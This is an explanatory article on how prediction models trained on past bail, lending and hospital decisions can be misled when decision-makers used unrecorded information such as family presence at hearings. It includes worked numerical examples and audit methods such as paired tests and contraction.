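# Prediction models trained on human decisions that used unrecorded information, with family presence at bail hearings as the example

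## How a model comes to predict that young defendants commit no crime

Courts, banks and hospitals use statistical models to predict outcomes for individual people, such as whether a defendant will return to court or a borrower will repay. Developers usually build these models from records of past cases in which a judge, a loan officer or a doctor made the decision. Those records often hold an outcome for only one of the possible decisions. A bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it made the loan, and a court learns whether a defendant returns only if a judge released the defendant. Machine-learning researchers call the outcome that a model should predict a "label", and they call labels that are available for only one of the possible decisions "selective labels".

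Selective labels would be manageable if the records held everything the decision-makers used, but they rarely do. A judge sees the defendant and anyone who came with them, while the database holds only details such as a charge code and a date of birth. If judges use the unrecorded information well, the people they release differ from the people they detain in ways the database doesn't show, and a model trained on the released can be badly wrong about everyone else. Researchers are still working on this problem. D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, says the core of it is that the evaluation data come from the same decision system that one hopes to improve.

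### The bail hearing and the risk model

Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge decides where the defendant will wait until the case ends. The judge can release the defendant outright, set bail, which is a sum of money the defendant must post to go free, or order detention. The judge does not decide guilt at this stage. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) describes the judge's task as purely one of predicting what the defendant will do if released. Most states ask judges to consider both the risk of a missed court date and the risk of a new offence, but New York, the paper's main setting, allowed only the first. Here, a failure means that a released defendant misses court or is rearrested before the case ends.

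Releasing the wrong person can lead to another crime, and detaining the wrong person jails someone whom the law presumes innocent. In New York City at the time of that study, detention lasted about two months on average. People who are detained also have a higher chance of conviction and worse job prospects afterwards. To reduce such mistakes, courts have looked for statistical help. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2019 count by the Pretrial Justice Institute, a reform organisation, that put over 60% of the US population in jurisdictions that use risk assessment tools.

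Kleinberg and colleagues built a model of this kind from New York City arrests between 2008 and 2013. Of 758,027 defendants who had faced a release decision, they set aside about a quarter for a final test and worked with the remaining 554,689. Judges had released 73.6% of these, and 15.2% of those released failed to appear in court. Each defendant had a row of recorded features, X: the current charge, the prior record, and age, which was the only demographic fact the algorithm received. Rows for released defendants also had an outcome, Y, equal to 1 for a failure (in New York, a missed court date) and 0 otherwise. The algorithm searched for the function of X that best matched those outcomes by adding together many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones.

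That search could use only released defendants. But the resulting function can be applied to any row of features, and Kleinberg and colleagues calculated a predicted risk for all defendants in their test data, including those whom judges had detained. A detained defendant's predicted risk can't be checked against an outcome. It is extrapolated from released defendants with similar rows, and its accuracy depends on why the judges detained these particular people.

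### Family in the courtroom

The reason may be something that judges saw but nobody recorded, such as how defendants behaved or what they wore. *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2018) uses demeanour as its example of unrecorded information, since defendants who seem responsible may be more likely both to go free without bail and to turn up in court later. Another possible reason is the presence of relatives in the public seats. Hinds (2025), in *The Shadow Defendants*, a study of the women who support men in the criminal courts, includes among their tasks coming to court to demonstrate a man's family and community ties. The women presumably expect judges to take notice.

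*The Selective Labels Problem* (Himabindu Lakkaraju and co-authors, 2017) gives a hypothetical example in which young defendants whose families attend the hearing tend to behave well after release. Judges notice this, so they release those defendants and detain the other young ones. The data record age but not family presence. The only young defendants with outcomes in the data are those who were released, and all of them behaved well, so an algorithm trained on these outcomes "falsely but confidently" learns that young people commit no crime.

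The example is hypothetical. It assumes a link between family presence and conduct, and Hinds's article does not measure that link either. Still, the mechanism requires nothing unusual, and nobody in the example is careless or prejudiced. The judges are good at their job, and the better they read the courtroom, the more misleading their records become for a model that has only those records.

Kleinberg and colleagues give a similar example in which the unrecorded feature signals higher risk instead of lower. Judges see gang tattoos on some young defendants, know that the tattoos are highly predictive of crime, and never release anyone who has one. The tattoos are not recorded in the data. Kleinberg and colleagues are concerned here with evaluating tools as much as with training them. To estimate what would happen if a tool released more people, an analyst has to fill in outcomes for the people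 judges detained. The obvious way is to copy the outcomes of released people with the same recorded features. The analyst would then give all young people the crime rate of those without tattoos, and would seriously understate the harm from a tool that released them all.

They add that this may not be a major problem in practice. They base this partly on two calculations of how bad the hidden risk could be, and partly on a second model, which they trained to predict the judges' decisions instead of the defendants' conduct. A rule that released defendants in order of their predicted chance of release, based on recorded features alone, did better than the real judges. They infer that the unrecorded influences on the judges were mostly noise, such as mood or an over-weighted impression. If that is right, unrecorded information did little damage to New York's data as a whole. But this finding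 is about averages, and judges who add noise across all their cases could still read one cue correctly in one group of defendants.

### The example court

This section uses an invented court, the example court, to illustrate the size of the error with made-up figures. The court hears 1,000 young defendants who look alike in the database, with the same age band and similar charges and records. Some have family at the hearing and others don't.

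| Young defendants in the invented court | Number | Failure rate if released | Failures if all go free | What the judges do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family present | 400 | 5% | 20 | Release |
| No family present | 600 | 50% | 300 | Detain |
| All young defendants | 1,000 | 32% | 320 | |

The judges release only the 400 young defendants whose families attend. Twenty of them fail, so the model learns a failure rate of 5% for young defendants. Since it has no column for family, it gives that score to all 1,000. If the court then adopts the model and releases every young defendant because of this score, the model predicts 50 failures, but 320 occur. The entire error comes from the 600 whom the judges used to hold, among whom the model predicts 30 failures and 300 occur. The "no crime" prediction described by Lakkaraju and co-authors is the limiting case in which the 5% is zero. The model would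 then score every young defendant at zero risk, while the true average would be 30%.

In symbols, the model estimates P(Y = 1 | X, released), the probability of failure among people with features X whom judges released. A tool that will score everybody needs P(Y = 1 | X), the probability among all people with those features if they were released. The two are related as follows:

P(Y = 1 | X) = P(released | X) × P(Y = 1 | X, released) + P(detained | X) × P(Y = 1 | X, detained)

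For the detained, Y stands for what they would have done had the judge let them go. In the invented court the sum is 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.50 = 0.32. Court records supply everything on the right-hand side except the final term, the 0.50. A model trained on released defendants in effect fills that blank with the 0.05 from the other group. Subtracting one probability from the other gives the size of the mistake:

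error = P(detained | X) × [P(Y = 1 | X, detained) − P(Y = 1 | X, released)]

which here is 0.6 × 0.45 = 0.27, the 27 points between 5% and 32%. The product is useful because it tells a supervisor where to worry. A difference between two probabilities cannot exceed 1, so the error for any group can never be larger than the share of the group that judges detained. Kleinberg and colleagues found that New York's judges released over 90% of defendants at the low end of predicted risk, where most defendants were. On average, the model's scores there could be too low by at most 10 points, which is reassuring, although for someone with a score of 5% it would still mean a tripling. Where judges detain most of a group, the formula gives no such comfort.

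The invented court also has older defendants, who fail at a rate of 20%. Judges release them without regard to family, so the model predicts their rate correctly. But it ranks the two groups in the wrong order, scoring older defendants as four times as risky as young ones, who actually fail at a rate of 32%. Suppose the court uses this ranking to try to reduce failures while keeping its total number of releases fixed. It detains 100 older defendants and frees 100 of the young people it had been holding. The model predicts that failures in this exchange will fall from 20 to 5, but they rise to 50, because the judges had already released the safer young defendants and only the riskier ones were left.

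Age can also mislead for a different reason, which is easily confused with this one. Kleinberg and colleagues credit Bushway and Smith (2007) with observing that if courts send all young offenders to a programme that lowers their risk, the data may show little or no relation between age and crime even though there is one. The courts' decision in that case changes how people behave, whereas in the family example it changes only whose behaviour is observed.

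Real judges are seldom this consistent. Suppose the judges in the invented court also release 120 of the 600 young defendants who came alone, picked more or less at random, and 60 of them fail. The records now show 80 failures among 520 released young defendants, or 15.4%, which is less than half of the true 32% and still below the 20% for older defendants. The judges would have to release 200 of the 600 before the observed rate for the young reached 20%, and it would stay below the true rate until they released all 600. Partial use of the cue therefore shrinks the error without removing it, and may make the error harder to notice. Most reviewers would find it odd if a model predicted no crime at all among the young, but a prediction of 15.4% looks ordinary.

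### Omission and selection

The silent error occurs only when judges use information that is missing from the data. Missing columns are common in prediction, and most cause no error of this kind. Judges' use of information is not a fault in itself either. The four possible versions of the invented court show that the error needs both conditions. In each version, the judges release 400 of the 1,000 young defendants.

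| | Judges ignore family | Judges release only those with family |
|---|---|---|
| **Family not recorded** | The model learns 32%. This is right on average, though it cannot separate the 5% group from the 50% group. | The model learns 5%. The truth is 32%, and nothing in the data hints at it. |
| **Family recorded** | The model learns 5% with family and 50% without. Both are right. | The data hold outcomes for defendants with family and none for those without. The gap is visible. |

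When judges ignore family, the 400 defendants they release are a fair sample of the 1,000. About 160 have family present, of whom 8 fail, and 240 do not, of whom 120 fail. That makes 128 failures in 400, or 32%. Leaving family out of the data makes the model less precise, because it gives the same score to two groups with very different risks, but a court that released everyone would still get the number of failures it expected.

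When judges select on a recorded feature, the resulting gap is visible in the data. A count of released defendants by age and family presence shows 400 young people with family and none without, so the data cannot support a prediction for young people who come alone. But someone has to make that count, because training the algorithm will not expose the gap. If it trains only on released young defendants, every row has the same value in the family column, so it cannot split on that column and still scores the other 600 at 5%. If the judges had also released the 120, a recorded family column would be enough to correct the error, because half of those 120 fail and the model could learn this from them.

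*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) represents the problem as a causal graph, a diagram of what influences what, in which a factor U and the outcome Y* are unobserved. U corresponds to the unrecorded information (Z), which in the invented court is whether family came to the hearing. The table also includes the unrecorded factor, in its rows, and the selection that hides outcomes, in its columns.

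The model goes wrong only if the unrecorded information also predicts the outcome, as the family example assumes. A judge who releases more people after a good lunch is selecting on something absent from the data, but lunch has no bearing on whether a defendant returns to court, so the released remain a fair sample and the model stays right on average. It therefore matters a great deal whether the unrecorded influences on New York's judges were noise. A court can produce a dangerous model even if another court with an identical database and release rate produces a sound one.

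### Why ordinary testing does not reveal the error

Machine learning developers normally check a model with a held-out test set, a group of cases they put aside before training. They compare the model's predictions with what happened in those cases, which catches a model that has memorised quirks of its training data. But the held-out cases come from the same court, and outcomes exist only for defendants whom judges released. If the developers in the invented court put aside 80 of the 400 released young defendants, the model predicts 4 failures among them and about 4 occur, so its calibration, the agreement between predicted and actual failure rates, looks perfect.

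A real test, on data from New York, had this limit. When Kleinberg and colleagues plotted predicted against observed failure rates for released defendants in their test data, the points lay almost exactly on the diagonal. The 1% of defendants with the highest predicted risk had a predicted failure rate of 62.6%, and those of them who were released failed to appear 56.3% of the time. This is good evidence about the people whom judges released, and a serious reason to think that judges were releasing some defendants whose records alone marked them as high risk. But it is not evidence about the people in jail, and the plot would look just as good in the invented court.

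"Human Decisions and Machine Predictions" reports an area under the curve, or AUC, of 0.707 for its model among released defendants. AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen failure a higher score than a randomly chosen success, so guessing would give 0.5. The paper argues that this standard measure of accuracy cannot show whether the model would improve decisions, because that also depends on how well judges already decide. If judges already sorted defendants perfectly into a riskier and a safer half, even a model with a very high AUC could not improve on their choice of whom to release. If judges released people at random, a model with a poor AUC could still help.

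More data does not help either, and it makes the wrong estimate look more certain. With 400 released young defendants and 20 failures, a conventional 95% interval for the failure rate runs from about 3% to 7%. With 40,000 released defendants and the same judges, it runs from 4.8% to 5.2%. Both intervals are far below 32%. The statistical uncertainty that software reports concerns only the released population, for which the estimate is precise, and this explains the "confidently" in "falsely but confidently."

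A stronger algorithm has the same problem. Kleinberg and colleagues trained theirs to minimise log loss, a standard penalty that grows as the predicted probability moves away from what happened. Among the released young defendants in the invented court, predicting 5% gives an average log loss of about 0.20, which is the minimum, while predicting the true 32% gives about 0.42. A better algorithm would only be better at finding that minimum. A developer following normal practice would reject the correct model, because its loss on the held-out set is more than twice as high.

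The most common statistical correction for an unrepresentative sample is to give more weight to the kinds of people it under-represents. In the invented court, judges release 40% of young defendants, so each released one would count 2.5 times. The 400 released defendants become 1,000 and their 20 failures become 50, so the failure rate is still 5%. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains why this correction fails. Such corrections assume that every case had some real chance of getting a label, which is no longer reasonable when experts choose whom to label by predicting the outcome itself. Sometimes the law excludes a group, as in New Hampshire, where defendants arrested for murder may be ineligible for release. In the invented court, the judges habitually detain young defendants who come alone, so these defendants have no chance of release,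 even though the chance estimated from their recorded features is 40%.

Testing on a later year, as Kleinberg and colleagues also did to check for changes over time, would detect a shift in the kinds of cases that reach the court. It would not detect this error if the judges kept releasing the same sort of people. Some evaluations can detect more, including contraction, which uses the differences between lenient and strict judges, but they need more than a table of released defendants with their features and outcomes. The 5% is correct within that table, and in the full database the 600 young people who came alone differ from the 400 only in what the judges decided about them. Someone who has sat in the courtroom is likely to be the first person able to identify the error.

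## Finding what decision-makers knew that the data omit

An observer can sit through a week of bail hearings with a printout of the court's data, note what the judge reads, sees and hears in each case, and cross out everything the printout also contains. The remaining items are candidates for the unrecorded information that can mislead a model. Interviews with judges and lawyers add items that an observer would miss, and examining the trained model sometimes provides a clue. A statistical test can then check whether the human decisions carry information beyond the recorded features. This test is best left until last because it can show that decision-makers know something the data omit without identifying what it is.

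### Comparing the courtroom with the data file

Pretrial hearings often take only a few minutes, so judges learn few things about a single case that the data omit. In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) compare what judges in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, knew with what the researchers' data contained. Both included the defendant's demographics, current charge and prior record. Only the judges had the police's narrative account of the arrest and saw the events in court, where police, prosecutors, defence lawyers and sometimes family members speak. In New York, Kleinberg and colleagues had details of only the most serious charge, while the judge knew the details of every charge.

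Some data files are narrower still. *Beyond the Algorithm* describes a risk tool that Picard, Watkins and colleagues built for research from the records of more than 175,000 people arrested in New York City in 2015. Four of its nine inputs describe criminal history, three describe the current case, and the others are age and gender. None concerns family, housing or work. The tool still reached an AUC of 0.745 for predicting a new arrest within two years, which is strong for the field. Good accuracy is therefore not evidence that the data include everything that matters.

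Interviews can show which of the missing items judges use. For *Redesigning NYC's Pretrial Release Assessment* (2021), the behavioural-science non-profit ideas42 interviewed 21 judges, nine assistant district attorneys and five defence attorneys across New York City's five boroughs. The judges often decided in two stages. Before the arraignment (the hearing at which they rule on release), they formed an impression from the papers, the defendant's appearance and other observations around the courtroom, such as whether a member of the defendant's family was present. They then used what they heard at the hearing to build reasons for or against that impression.

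The interviews are direct evidence that real judges notice family presence, but they do not establish how much weight judges give it or whether it predicts anything. Asked how likely a defendant's return should be to justify release, one judge answered, "I have never thought about it that way." Interviewers will probably learn more by asking judges why they made a particular decision the day before than by asking for probabilities.

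Official documents can shorten the search. The interview sheet that New York judges received from 2003 to 2019 included a note about factors in the bail statute that the sheet did not cover, such as the defendant's mental condition, the weight of the evidence and the possible sentence. Anyone could find such omissions without visiting a courtroom by comparing the statute with a list of the database's columns.

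### Which omissions matter

Most items in such an inventory can be missing from the data without harming a prediction model. A missing item misleads the model in the way described earlier only if judges act on it and it also predicts failure, so each item needs sorting by whether it meets both conditions.

Judges may use an item for a purpose other than prediction. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021), in *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers*, give the example of sentencing, where a judge may weigh culpability, remorse and what society thinks the offender deserves, as well as the risk of reoffending. They use the term "omitted payoff bias" for the mistake of judging a decision by one outcome when the decision-maker cared about several. Adding a column for remorse might not improve a prediction of rearrest, yet an evaluation that ignores remorse could count a defensible sentence as an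 error. Bail decisions have narrower aims, which is one reason so much research focuses on them. But even in New York, where the law allowed judges to consider only the risk of a missed court date, ideas42 found that judges wanted their sheet to keep some information with little predictive value "for other purposes".

Other influences on judges only add noise to their decisions. Ludwig and Mullainathan cite a study by Eren and Mocan in which Louisiana judges gave sentences about 6% longer after Louisiana State University's football team lost unexpectedly. They also cite Heyes and Saberian, who found that a 10-degree rise in outdoor temperature made immigration judges 7% less likely to rule for an applicant. A model gains nothing from data on such influences, and leaving them out is one of its advantages over a judge.

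The table gives a provisional sorting for a bail court. It is a list of hypotheses to check.

| What the judge may know | Where a record might exist | What it may do |
|---|---|---|
| Lesser charges | Court papers | Predict failure |
| Police account of the arrest | Police report | Predict failure, or bear on the strength of the case |
| Prosecutor's recommendation | Court recording or notes | Predict failure, or merely sway the judge |
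| Family in the courtroom | Often nowhere | Predict failure, or show who depends on the defendant |
| Grooming and facial appearance | Booking photograph | Predict failure a little, or lead the judge astray |
| Hot weather | Weather records | Add noise |

Several items could fall under more than one heading, and a judge's own account won't always settle which one applies, because a judge who relies on an irrelevant impression presumably believes it is relevant. Kleinberg and colleagues found that the unrecorded influences on New York judges were mostly noise. That is a reason to expect many false candidates on the list, but it doesn't show which ones are false.

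### New York's question about support in court

Bail interviewers in New York once recorded a form of the family cue. In 1961 the Vera Foundation began the Manhattan Bail Project, whose staff interviewed people soon after arrest about their homes, families and jobs, and recommended release without bail for those with strong enough ties to the community. The New York City Criminal Justice Agency, a non-profit, later conducted similar interviews. According to Kleinberg and colleagues, it based its recommendations to judges on six items: a telephone, an address in the New York area, a full-time activity such as work or school, any earlier warrants for missing court, any open cases, and whether the defendant expected someone to come to court in support.

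The sample 2003 sheet that ideas42 reproduced has eight questions. The additional two ask how long the defendant has lived at the current address and whether the defendant lives with a close relative. Only six of the eight seem to have counted toward the score, since the sample shows six point values that add up to its total of 7. The fictional defendant expects nobody at the arraignment and appears to lose one point for it, but appears to gain five for having no earlier warrant. If so, the answer about who was expected at the arraignment could decide a close case but could not outweigh a history of missed court dates.

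Even this recorded answer may not have reached a modeller, since a fact can be on paper in every case packet and still be missing from the data used to build a model. Kleinberg and colleagues do not mention it among the inputs to their algorithm. They treat the checklist as an aid to the judges, so their study compares an algorithm with judges who also had the agency's recommendation.

The updated sheet, in use since January 2020, dropped the question about expected support. To design it, two research groups, Crime Lab New York and Luminosity, analysed over 1.6 million New York cases to find the best predictors of court appearance. The sheet scores warrants, convictions, pending cases, years at the last two addresses and whether the defendant can be reached by phone. In the sample that ideas42 reproduces, expected support is not among these scored factors or the unscored interview answers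 printed beside them.

The developers probably dropped this item because the answer added little once they knew about warrants and convictions, although ideas42 does not give the reason. The omission is weaker evidence than it looks that support in court does not matter. The developers could observe court appearance only for people who had been released. If judges released defendants without support only when something else reassured them, such as a convincing account from the lawyer, the unsupported people in the data would be unusually reliable, and support would look less useful than it is. An item can also add little across 1.6 million cases and still matter a good deal for one group, such as young defendants.

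The old question also did not measure what the judge saw. An interviewer recorded whether the defendant expected anyone to come, before the judge saw who came. A defendant might say yes out of hope, or a cousin might turn up unexpectedly. Arraignment in New York takes place within 24 hours of arrest, so a defendant may not have reached anyone, and a relative who has heard may be at work, looking after children or several hours away. A mother who cannot leave her shift may still make sure that her son attends every later hearing.

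A column for expected support would therefore only partly solve the example court's problem. Among defendants who gave the same answer, the invented judges would still release those whose relatives came and detain the others. The reasons expected relatives don't come also affect how good a cue their presence is in real courts. If absence mostly reflects shift work, distance and short notice, it is better evidence of a family's circumstances than of the defendant's reliability, and judges who rely on it will detain people because their relatives have inflexible jobs. When nobody comes, an observer compiling the inventory should record that and try to note why.

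### What booking photographs revealed about judges

Some information missing from court records can be partly recovered from other archives. The Mecklenburg sheriff's office, for example, posts mug shots on a public website. Ludwig and Mullainathan combined these photographs with court and prison records for 51,751 arrests between January 2017 and January 2020. They trained models to predict the judge's decision to detain rather than the defendant's later conduct. One model used the administrative record, and another used only the photograph's pixels.

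With both sources combined, the AUC for predicting detention was 0.780. With the photograph alone, it was 0.625. Since guessing gives 0.5, the photograph captured 0.125 of a possible 0.280, or about 45% of the predictable signal. Measured by variance explained, the share was 27%. Detention rates differed by 20.4 percentage points between the quarters of defendants whose faces the model scored most and least likely to lead to detention. The difference between people arrested for violent and non-violent crimes was only 4.8 points.

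Age, gender, race, skin colour and the facial traits that psychologists had already studied explained less than a quarter of the variation in the photograph model's predictions. To find out what else the model was using, the researchers generated pairs of artificial faces that differed mainly in their predicted chance of detention and asked study participants to describe the difference. Participants named two features, which the researchers called "well-groomed" and "heavy-faced". Judges detained the most well-groomed quarter of defendants 5.5 percentage points less often than the least well-groomed quarter, and the most heavy-faced quarter 7 points less often than the least heavy-faced. People playing the judge in a laboratory experiment also responded to these features when the researchers varied them at random, which supports a causal effect but does not prove that the features influence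 real judges.

Staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society did not recognise these patterns. This seriously limits what interviews can reveal, because people who work in bail courts every day can fail to name a cue that influences decisions there.

Whether the cue is a sound guide to risk is harder to determine. Among released defendants, the photograph score did go with a higher rate of rearrest, so judges were not reacting to pure noise. But they seem to have reacted too strongly. By the researchers' calculation, if judges used the face only as a guide to risk, each unit of the photograph score would have to go with 1.141 units of rearrest risk. Among the released it went with 0.6127. Outcomes for the detained 23.3% are missing, as always, so the researchers asked how strong the link (A) would have to be among them to make up the difference:

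0.767 × 0.6127 + 0.233 × A = 1.141

The answer is A = 2.88, nearly five times the figure for released defendants. That value would imply a 59-point difference in rearrest risk between the top and bottom quarters of the photograph score. The difference in risk between people arrested for felonies and people arrested for lesser offences was 7.8 points. The researchers tentatively conclude that the judges' use of the face reflects error.

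This argument is persuasive for faces, because it is hard to believe that facial appearance could separate the detained so sharply by risk. It would be weaker for family presence. The invented court does contain a large difference between released and detained people, and nobody can dismiss such a difference as absurd without knowing more about families. The paper also acknowledges a problem with using rearrest as the outcome, which is that police decide whom to arrest. If they react to faces as judges do, the measured link between appearance and rearrest is partly a product of policing.

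### Reading the model and counting the cases

Developers may have found an omission when a pattern in the trained model contradicts what people in the field know. Such patterns are easy to see in models that add up a separate contribution from each feature. For a more complicated model, such as a boosted model made of hundreds of small trees, a developer can change one feature while holding the others fixed and plot how the average prediction changes. Earlier research found a strong relationship between age and crime, as Kleinberg and colleagues note, so if a model scores young defendants as the safest, developers should ask why.

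The best-known discovery of this kind came in the 1990s, when researchers compared several machine-learning methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. One method produced readable rules, including one that patients with asthma had a lower risk of death. Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment brought their death rate below that of other patients. The team decided against using its most accurate model, a neural network, partly because nobody could tell what similar patterns it might contain. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana and co-authors trained a model with separately readable terms, found the asthma pattern again, and pointed out that an expert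 could remove or correct the asthma term.

If a hospital had followed the rule, it would have sent asthmatic patients home and taken away the care that had made them look safe. As in the bail example, the group looked safe because experts recognised its danger. But the bail data lack outcomes for the riskier people, whereas the pneumonia records included an outcome for every patient, and treatment had changed those outcomes. Data on young offenders have the same flaw when courts send them to a programme that lowers their risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20% of asthmatic patients would die under ordinary care and 5% under intensive care. Complete records would show the 5%, and no amount of follow-up would reveal the 20%. In the bail example, the court could learn the missing rate by releasing some of the people it now detains.

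To help distinguish selective labels from the effects of treatment, an analyst should tabulate, for each group the model scores, the number of people, the share with known outcomes, and the treatment or conditions they received. If a group looks safe and many of its outcomes are missing, selective labels may be the cause. If it looks safe and its outcomes are complete, but its treatment was unusually intensive, the treatment may be the cause.

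Both can occur in the same court. Defendants who post bail have money at stake, which gives them another reason to return, so the bail itself may partly explain their good attendance.

The groups in the table should be narrow, because release rates can vary widely within a broad group. New York's judges released almost three-quarters of defendants overall but only 48.5% of the 1% with the highest predicted risk, so more than half of the outcomes in that group are missing. Tabulating by combinations such as age and charge also helps, since the overall rate for young people may not show that few of those facing one kind of charge were released.

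A model of the judges' decisions, like the one in the photograph study, provides a further check. If the recorded features predict almost perfectly whom judges release, unrecorded information can add little. In Mecklenburg, the administrative record and the photograph together explained only about 11% of the variance in detention decisions. Yes-or-no decisions are generally hard to predict, so unrecorded information does not explain all of the remaining variance. Some or all of it could be noise, and separating the two requires data on outcomes.

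### Testing whether human decisions add information

*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) proposes a test for whether decision-makers used information missing from the data. Suppose two patients have identical recorded features, and a doctor admits one and sends the other home. If the doctor chose between them arbitrarily, both patients were equally likely to come to harm. If doctors regularly admit the one who later comes to harm, they probably know something that the features don't record.

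Formally, let X be the recorded features, Y the outcome and D the human decision, understood as a prediction of the outcome. The hypothesis under test is that Y and D are independent given X, which means that once X is known the decision carries no further information about the outcome. The test has five steps:

1. Match cases into pairs with identical or nearly identical recorded features, without using any case twice.
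2. Count the mistakes in the actual decisions, such as patients sent home who came to harm and patients admitted who did not need it.
3. For each pair, toss a fair coin and exchange the two decisions if it lands heads. The features and outcomes stay where they were.
4. Count the mistakes in this artificial data set, and repeat the coin-tossing many times.
5. Calculate the share of artificial data sets with fewer mistakes than the real one, breaking ties at random.

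If that share is very small, luck is a poor explanation for the decision-makers' success within pairs, and the test rejects the hypothesis that they added nothing. An exchange changes the number of mistakes only when the two people received different decisions and had different outcomes. It then either adds one mistake of each type or removes one of each, so the result does not depend on whether a missed emergency is worse than an unnecessary admission.

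Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to the emergency departments of three hospitals with acute gastrointestinal bleeding between 2014 and 2018. They compared doctors' decisions about whether to admit these patients with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard risk score computed from nine characteristics such as blood pressure, pulse and haemoglobin. They counted an outcome as adverse if the patient received an urgent intervention to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or returned to hospital within 30 days after being sent home.

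By simple accuracy the doctors did badly. They admitted 86% of patients, although only about 42% had an adverse outcome, and their decisions were right 55% of the time. A rule that admitted everyone with a score above 1 was right 60% of the time and still caught 98% of the patients with adverse outcomes, compared with the doctors' 99%. On these figures an administrator might conclude that the score could replace the doctors. The paired test gave a different picture:

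| Pairs compared | Pairs in which an exchange would change the number of mistakes | Of these, pairs in which the doctors had admitted the right patient | Test result (p-value) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 5 | 0.061 |
| 250 | 13 | 12 | 0.003 |
| 500 | 23 | 21 | below 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 44 | 42 | below 0.001 |
| 1,808 | 70 | 66 | below 0.001 |

The two patients in a pair had identical features, except in 265 of the 1,808 pairs in the last row. In the row with 1,000 pairs, an exchange would change nothing in 956. In the other 44, the doctors had admitted the right patient 42 times. So they had information that the nine characteristics lacked, even though a simple threshold on the score matched or beat them on average. The paper's explanation is that an expert may combine information crudely and inconsistently, and lose to a formula that uses less information well.

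The result held when the researchers paired patients by the score instead of its nine inputs. With 1,000 pairs, 36 exchanges would have added mistakes and 3 would have removed them. Matching on the score is useful for models with hundreds of features, where exact matches are rare, because it tests whether people can distinguish cases that get the same prediction from the model.

The test does not identify the doctors' extra information. Alur and colleagues mention blood-thinning medicine as one candidate, since it can worsen bleeding, is not part of the score and may not be in the patient's electronic record. "Unrecorded" here means only that the information was not among the features used for matching. Some of it could have been elsewhere in the hospital's files, and a model given more features could then use it too. The p-value also doesn't measure how valuable the information is. With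 44 informative pairs in 1,000, the doctors' advantage could be confined to a small share of patients.

A negative result would be weaker evidence than a positive one. If doctors had admitted nearly everyone, few pairs would contain two different decisions, and the test could miss real expertise. Imperfect matching can cause false alarms, because doctors may be responding to a recorded difference between the two patients in a pair. With identical pairs and 1,000 rounds of coin-tossing, the chance of a false alarm exceeds the chosen threshold by at most about 0.001. This guarantee weakens as the number of non-identical pairs grows.

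The test also requires an outcome that is available for everyone and unaffected by the decision. The hospital study came reasonably close to meeting these conditions. It counted patients who went home and later returned to the same hospital system. For admitted patients, a specialist, not the emergency doctor, usually decided whether an urgent intervention was needed. But admission itself may have made an intervention more likely, because admitted patients were already where interventions happen. Admission and adverse outcomes would then be correlated even if the emergency doctor had no special insight.

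Bail data fail the first requirement. Outcomes exist only for released defendants, all of whom received the same decision, so there are no differing decisions to exchange. Comparing people released outright with people released on bail would break the second requirement, because bail is meant to change behaviour.

*Discretion in the Loop* (2025) extends the test to college advisers, who choose which students to help. It checks whether the advisers' actions predict later outcomes among students with the same administrative data. The paper treats such a link as necessary but not sufficient for what it calls expertly targeted action. That caution is warranted, because help that works would also produce a link between action and outcome.

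Two papers from 2024 relax the requirement for near-identical pairs. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* forms larger groups of cases within which no model from a chosen class has significant predictive power, then uses human judgment to tell those cases apart. In its experiments, people did not beat the algorithms on average but were more accurate on particular groups, which the method could identify in advance. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* uses the same approach to add human input only where it improves on any feasible algorithm.

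Missing outcomes remain the obstacle for bail. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) considers decision-makers who see more than the recorded features and whose decisions determine which outcomes are known. Here it derives only a range of possible answers, and only for a specific way of counting errors. To get a single answer, the paper assumes that among people with the same recorded features, missing outcomes resemble observed ones, and that everyone had some chance of release. The judges in the invented example violate the first assumption because they base release on family presence.

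## Comparing the model with lenient and strict judges

If a risk model would recommend detaining someone whom the judge released, court records show whether that person failed. An analyst can then tell whether detention would have prevented a failure or jailed someone needlessly, without assuming anything about missing outcomes. But if the model would recommend releasing someone whom the judge detained, the records don't show what that person would have done if released. Kleinberg and colleagues call the missing-outcome problem in bail "one-sided" for this reason, and they based much of their evaluation on cases in which the judge released the defendant.

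The asymmetry exists because we know in advance how detention affects the outcome. A person in jail cannot skip a court date or commit a crime on the street. Lending has the same asymmetry, since a refused applicant cannot default on the loan. Hospital admission lacks it, because an admitted patient can still die. An analyst who simulates admitting a patient who was sent home has to guess how admission would have changed the outcome.

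One judge's records are not enough to evaluate a model, even one that only adds detentions to that judge's decisions. Detaining more people reduces failures whoever they are, so such a model will appear to help even if it picks people at random. The analyst needs to know how many failures a human would have prevented with the same number of detentions. A stricter judge who hears similar cases provides that comparison.

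### Contraction step by step

*The Selective Labels Problem* introduced a method for this comparison and named it contraction, because it shrinks the set of people whom a lenient judge released. An analyst carries it out in five steps:

1. Find the judge, or group of judges, with the highest release rate.
2. Leave in detention everyone whom that judge detained. Their outcomes are missing, and the method never needs them.
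3. Rank the people whom the judge released by the model's score.
4. Detain the highest-scored of them, on paper, until the release rate falls to that of a stricter judge.
5. Count the failures among those who remain free, divide by the number of cases the lenient judge heard, and compare the result with the stricter judge's.

Suppose two judges in the invented court each hear 100 older defendants. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 fail. The strict judge releases 80, of whom 15 fail. To match the strict judge's release rate, the analyst removes the 10 people with the highest model scores from the lenient judge's 90. Five of those 10 failed, so 80 people remain free, with 13 failures, two fewer than under the strict judge.

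Removing 10 people at random would have left 16 failures on average, so the strict judge's choices were barely better than chance. A perfect model would have removed 10 people who failed, leaving 8 failures.

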